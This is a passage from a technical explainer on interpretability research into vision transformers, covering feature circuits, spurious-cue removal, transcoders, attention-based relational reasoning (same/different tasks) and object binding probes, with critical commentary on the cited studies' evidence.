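| 9 to 10 | Granny Smith continues | strongest edges join similar features | possibly neither |

This circuit does not show whether attention or an MLP carries out any given step. Recognising the apple's outline requires information from several patches, so attention must have contributed at some point, possibly well before layer 6. An MLP could then combine "green" and "round" within one token. Attention could also copy an existing "Granny Smith" feature from one token to another, and averaging over tokens would make these two cases look the same.

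The step from layer 8 to layer 9 is the most important for composition and also the least certain. The specific feature appears where the error term contributes strongly, so the named features only partly account for it. Colour and shape may well be combined at this step, but the circuit doesn't establish that they are the main sources of the feature.

Kim and colleagues present the step from layer 3 to layer 4 as an example of composition. Two features in layer 3 have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62. This increase is weak evidence of composition, because the sum of any two perpendicular directions of equal length with those similarities would reach 0.65. Another feature in layer 3 has a similarity of 0.68 on its own, which is higher than the sum's.

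Some other circuits look more like parts being assembled. For a photograph of a tabby cat, whiskers and an eye at layer 8 lead to a cat's face at layer 9, and stripes and fur then contribute to a tabby feature at layer 10. In the early layers, colour contrasts lead to lines, lines to curves, and lines and curves to a more complex curve. Kim and colleagues note that these early steps match circuits other researchers had found in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. The edges in all these circuits are estimates of the same kind.

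### Removing graffiti from freight cars

In the classifier's circuit for "freight car", a graffiti feature, a container feature and a wheel feature at layer 9 all lead to a freight-car feature at layer 10. Graffiti is a spurious cue, since it often appears on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car. Kim and colleagues looked for such cues in seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had identified as problematic. For each class, they examined the circuit of a single image, picked one spurious feature by hand and removed it from the model. The other spurious features included bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas and water jets for fireboats.

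They then measured how well the class score separates images that show the class from images that show only the cue. They used AUC, which is the probability that a random image showing the class scores higher than a random image showing only the cue.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Spurious features removed | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

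SpuFix, an existing method, analyses all the training images of each class. Removing one feature per class achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, so a feature found in one image evidently matters for other images of that class too.

Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but accuracy on the seven classes may have fallen much more. The overall drop corresponds to about 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and the seven classes have only 350 images in total. If all the losses were in these classes, about one in seven of their images would be newly misclassified. Accuracy on the seven classes alone would be more informative.

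Like replacing car tokens with aeroplane tokens in CLIP, this edit is a causal test, and it provides evidence that the removed features contribute to the class scores. It doesn't show that graffiti acts through the freight-car feature at layer 10, because attention could also carry the information to the class token by another route. Measuring the freight-car feature before and after removing graffiti, and then the wheels, would directly test whether it is built from them.

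### Separating MLPs from attention

Replacing only the MLPs is one way to avoid merging the two parts of a block. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so its features belong to a known step of the computation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract concepts, such as a burning face for "angry".

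Perceptual features such as colours and shapes dominated the CLIP circuits at every layer, but the share of objects, abstract concepts and written text grew with depth. The path to a concept was often less orderly than in the Granny Smith circuit. Along some paths, the features' labels became steadily closer in meaning to the target concept, but along others the similarity stayed flat, peaked early, or fell and rose again.

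Ding and colleagues then added noise to the features on the most important paths. Fairly strong noise on the features that accounted for half of the total importance reduced the probability of the correct concept by a factor of more than seven. Matched random interventions had far smaller effects. The selected features therefore matter for the output. But the noise affected features of all kinds at once, so the result doesn't show that "fire" is a necessary step between red pixels and "angry".

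The labels on these paths also call for caution, because the method labels a feature only with things that GPT-5-nano, a small language model, found in the same icon. The path for a burning face can therefore easily include "fire", even if the feature responds to orange shapes in general.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested how well such features can stand in for the MLPs of CLIP's ViT-B/32. Their version reconstructs each MLP's output from sparse features of the same layer and all earlier ones, and leaves attention unchanged. These are the accuracies on 100 ImageNet classes:

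| MLPs replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.42% |
| All layers, class token only | 80.86% |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 80.44% |
| All layers, all tokens | 68.90% |

The second row is an easy test, since Gandelsman and colleagues had already found that the MLPs' direct contributions to the class token matter little. The last row shows that small errors in the image tokens accumulate when the replacement includes the early layers. Simple features would have to start combining in those layers, so a circuit made of such features is least reliable there.

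The sparse features also suggested that image tokens rely mostly on the current layer's features, while the class token draws on many layers. This describes how the transcoder reconstructs the output, and the original MLP doesn't necessarily compute it from the same features. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which builds concept circuits from the same kind of transcoder, reports similar limits, in that its method reflects attention only indirectly and its graphs of the whole model don't fully capture causal relations.

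Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, do separate attention from MLPs. Each node in their graph is a single attention head or MLP. To test each connection, they run the model on a photograph and on a copy in which an image generator has painted over the object. They then feed the copy's signal through one connection at a time and discard it if the score for the correct class hardly changes.

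This can show that an MLP's output matters to a later attention layer, which the residual replacement model can't. But its nodes are unnamed, and even a head with a known role, such as colour, may pass on several kinds of information, so the method doesn't identify which concept is passed along a route. Kim and colleagues do name the concepts, but they combine the routes through attention and the MLP. Applying the same intervention to single named features, separately for attention and the MLP, could show which of the two components turns "green" and "round" into "Granny Smith".

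## How attention relates two objects

The labels "green", "round" and "Granny Smith" can all describe one apple, but a relation such as "left of" holds between two objects. If one picture shows a cylinder to the left of a cone and another shows the cone on the left, both have the same list of parts, so the list doesn't determine the relation. This makes relations a harder test of composition than object labels. A network could recognise a fire engine by adding up evidence from ladders and wheels wherever they are, but it can't identify "left of" this way because the relation depends on the positions of both objects.

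CLIP's similarity score does badly on such relations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) found that CLIP's text vectors cluster by the shapes mentioned in a sentence, with no clear separation between different arrangements of those shapes. In *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026), the ordinary score of CLIP's ViT-B/16 reached 0.498 for left and right and 0.504 for above and below, where guessing gives 0.5. Another readout of the same model reached 0.807 and 0.783. The model has information about the arrangement that its similarity score doesn't use, so a failed comparison with text is weak evidence that the image tokens don't represent a relation.

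### Same or different

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studies one of the simplest relations, whether two objects are the same. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and fills either one large patch or a block of four smaller ones on a white background.

In the discrimination task, an image contains two objects, and the answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. In the relational match-to-sample task, there are two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. The model therefore has to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results.

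A list of labels would be enough for the first task, because only a "same" image has a single colour and a single shape. It isn't enough for the second task, which also depends on how the objects are paired. For example, an image might contain two red crosses, a blue star and a green square. If the crosses form a pair, that pair matches and the other doesn't, so the answer is "different". If each cross is paired with another object, neither pair matches, so the answer is "same".

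Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned six Base-size vision transformers on 6,400 images per task. They tested the discrimination models, without further training, on realistic pictures of 3D objects on a table.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Realistic images | Two stages of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | yes |
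| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | yes, less cleanly |
| ImageNet classifier | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | loosely |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | no |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | no |
| None | none | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | no |

Guessing would give 50% in every column.

### Where the objects' patches attend

The last column comes from measuring where each attention head directs the attention of the objects' patches. For an object $o$ with $|o|$ patches, the share that leaves the object is

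$$g_o = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i\in o}\;\sum_{j\notin o} A_{ij}$$

where $j$ runs over the other object and the background but not the class token. A head's score is the larger of the two objects' shares, averaged over 1,000 images. Heads near 0 are local, and heads near 1 are global. Lepori and colleagues also split the attention by destination and plotted, for each layer, the highest share that any single head gave to the same object, the other object or the background.

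In CLIP's ViT-B/16, with layers numbered from 0, attention within an object peaked at layer 3. In the discrimination task, attention to the other object rose through the early layers and peaked at layer 6. In match-to-sample, it peaked at layer 5, and attention between the two pairs peaked later. Local heads dominated the first half of the network, which Lepori and colleagues call the perceptual stage, and global heads dominated the second half, which they call the relational stage.

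The second name fits only part of the second half. Heads that attend to blank background also count as global, and after layer 6 nearly all attention leaving the objects went to the background. These background tokens probably store information about the whole image, as high-norm tokens do in other models. Heads that link the two objects are therefore most prominent for only a layer or two.

The table also shows that the two-stage pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right answers. MAE lacked it but outperformed the ImageNet classifier on both tasks. DINOv2 showed it on the realistic images, where its accuracy was no better than chance. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data produces the pattern. The order of the table fits that explanation, but the models also differ in what they were trained to do.

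A high attention weight also doesn't show whether the model passes on colour, shape or position, or whether its answer depends on it.

### Swapping a colour or a shape

To find out what the objects' tokens contain, Lepori and colleagues swapped parts of them between images. The method, distributed alignment search, looks for a part of the vector that represents one property. For colour, it works like this:

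1. Take a base image with the answer "different" in which only the colours differ, such as an orange cross and a brown cross.
2. Take a source image that contains a brown object and also has the answer "different".
3. Run the model on both images up to a chosen layer, and rotate the vectors of the orange cross and the brown source object with a learned matrix $R$.
4. Copy the coordinates selected by a learned mask $m$ from the source to the base, and rotate back:

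$$\tilde z = R^\top\big(m\odot R z_{\text{source}} + (1-m)\odot R z_{\text{base}}\big)$$

5. Run the remaining layers. The swap succeeds if the answer changes to "same".

Since both images start with the answer "different", copying the source image's answer would not change the answer. The swap has to transfer the colour and leave the shape unchanged. Other trials turn "same" into "different", and a separate search repeats the procedure for shape.

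In CLIP, swapping either colour or shape succeeded in the early layers, but the success rate fell to chance or below from layer 5 onwards. DINOv2 gave similar results, and the other models separated colour from shape less well. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the source image, and the success rate did not rise above chance.

Unlike the attention pattern, this shows that the early tokens represent colour and shape in separate parts of the vector and that the model uses both to answer. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that a learned rotation can sometimes find directions the model doesn't normally use, but the control makes this less likely.

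The failure from layer 5 onwards is harder to interpret. The model may have finished comparing the objects by then, so that a new colour comes too late to affect the result. Or it may have copied the old colour to other tokens, which the swap leaves unchanged. In either case, other tokens must have received relevant information before layer 6, where attention between the objects peaks in the discrimination task. The boundary between the stages is therefore less sharp than their names suggest.

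### Unfamiliar colours and shapes

A network could solve these tasks by memorising which of the 256 objects match. An ideal comparison would instead work for any property, for example by subtracting one colour vector from the other and checking whether the result is zero.

Lepori and colleagues tested this by replacing the colour or shape part of both objects' vectors with something new. Two identical replacements should turn "different" into "same", and two different ones should do the opposite. They made the replacements in four ways:

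| Replacement | Result in CLIP |
|---|---|
| Sum of two familiar vectors | most successful |
| Average of two familiar vectors | somewhat less successful |
| Each coordinate drawn separately from its usual range | limited success |
| Random numbers | no success |

All four worked best in layers 2 and 3, if they worked at all. The comparison therefore extends beyond the colours and shapes in the training images, but only to vectors that resemble familiar ones. In ViT-B/16, the successful replacements also had the advantage of keeping the differences between an object's four patches, whereas the last two put the same vector in all four. This probably isn't the main reason they worked better, since ViT-B/32, where each object fills a single patch, gave broadly similar results.

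Tests with new images agree. On completely new shapes and colours, CLIP's ViT-B/32 reached 95.8% in discrimination and 90.5% in match-to-sample.

### A direction for "same"

The match-to-sample task requires an intermediate judgement of whether the objects in each pair are the same or different. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to decode this judgement from the pair's tokens, and its accuracy reached its ceiling at about layer 5 and stayed there. They then added the probe's "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made CLIP behave as if the pair didn't match. In deeper layers it mostly failed, although the probe could still decode the judgement there. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect.

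This is the best evidence of composition in the study. A single direction worked for pairs with different colours and shapes, so it represents a relation rather than a property of either object. The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the ImageNet classifier, DINO and MAE. MAE still reached 93.4% accuracy, so a model can solve most of the task without such a general direction.

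### Training the stages into a new network

Lepori and colleagues also tried to produce the two stages in untrained networks by adding terms to the loss. One term makes the tokens at layer 3 represent shape and colour in separate halves of the vector. The other rewards some heads for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For match-to-sample, it also rewards attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9. Training used only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour.

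| Added to the loss | Discrimination | Match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Attention pattern | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | not given | 94.1% |

Further runs tested each part of the attention pattern in match-to-sample. Attention between paired objects mattered far more for learning the task than attention within objects. Among the runs that included the term for shape and colour, the full combination reached 91.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 87.7% without the reward for attention within objects, and to 49.9% without the reward for attention between paired objects. Part of the overall gain may come from the shape and colour labels, which ordinary training on the task doesn't provide.

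These results concern what helps a small network learn, and CLIP may not depend on the same attention. Its class token could collect information about each object separately, and an MLP could then compare them. Knocking out attention between the two objects around layers 5 and 6 of the fine-tuned CLIP would test this directly, but Lepori and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Relations between whole images

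The models in the study were fine-tuned on the tasks, which may have encouraged the two stages. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order in vision-language models without such training. These models saw two sample images with a shared pattern, such as small-large-small, and chose which of two further images belonged with them. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other had the samples' objects in a different pattern, so matching objects would lead to the wrong choice.

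GPT-5.4-mini chose the matching relation 32% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose it every time. Asking the smaller model to reason step by step raised its rate to 83%. In the open models, Minegishi and colleagues compared the vectors at the last token of each image. These vectors grouped the images by their objects in early layers of the language model and by their relation in late layers.

They also changed the output of single attention heads. In each model, one head had the largest effect in favour of the relation and another in favour of the objects. Changing either one could shift the difference between the two answers' logits by about 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This is causal evidence that attention heads affect the choice. But answers given after step-by-step reasoning did not depend on the relational heads, so the models have more than one way to reach the relation.

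### Which patches belong together

In Lepori and colleagues' images, objects fit neatly into blocks of patches. To compare two overlapping deer in a photograph, a model would first need to work out which patches belong to which deer. Cognitive scientists call this grouping of features into objects "binding".

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, a different group from the one behind CLIP Surgery, looked for binding with a probe that takes two image tokens $x$ and $y$ and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

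$$p = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. In DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would give 72.6% accuracy, and a single threshold on the distance between patch embeddings gave 77.2%.

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each token that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches at layer 18. They then retrained a simple segmentation layer on the output. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and the score for labelling classes from 44.1 to 39.2. The loss used in DINO's training also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675.

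This suggests the shuffled part is useful, but it may contain more than binding. Shuffling an equally large random part of the tokens would provide a comparison. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance. They also found that attention correlated only weakly with the probe's scores, at 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers.

The accuracy figure also hides large differences between pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a similar probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6% on the largest. For two patches of the same object at distance $d$, the probability that the probe links them roughly follows

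$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On COCO images, this probability fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Some of what looks like binding therefore reflects how close the patches are or whether they share a class.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removed both cues by comparing pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, matched for distance and direction. It used the models' own vectors and attention instead of a trained probe, and chose the layer and head on separate images. In DINOv2, the similarity of the residual-stream vectors gave an AUC of 0.565 on COCO, barely above chance (0.5), while the best head's attention gave 0.738. Attention can thus distinguish two zebras with similar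 tokens. In most models, this ability was concentrated in a few heads, which may be why the overall correlation with attention was weak.

Some early heads seem to group patches by following outlines. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained probes on images of two identical blobs, then scrambled the patches to break the outlines. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points but stayed above 80%, so outlines are only one of several cues. Mean-ablating the five heads most sensitive to continuous outlines usually reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. The effect was clear only in some layers, and they call the result somewhat preliminary.

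The three tests rank the models differently:

| Pretraining | Li and colleagues, photographs | Tartaglini and Lepori, intact blobs | *Objects as Addresses*, attention AUC on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 98.7% | 0.738 |
| ImageNet classifier | 84.2% | 95.5% | 0.625 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 91.3% | 0.746 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 99.0% | 0.765 |

MAE ranks last in the first test and first in the other two. The first column comes from Large models and the others from Base models, so model size may play a part. But Li and colleagues' conclusion that binding is markedly weaker in MAE doesn't hold for every measure of binding.

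*Objects as Addresses* also tested whether editing a patch's query can change which person a head attends to. In 215 photographs with several people, it replaced the part of the query that selects a region of the image, for a patch on one person, with the same part from a patch on another person. The head's attention moved to the second person, whereas an equally large random change to the query had little effect. Later heads that also distinguish individuals still favoured the first person, so the rest of the network doesn't seem to rely on that head alone to tell the two people apart.
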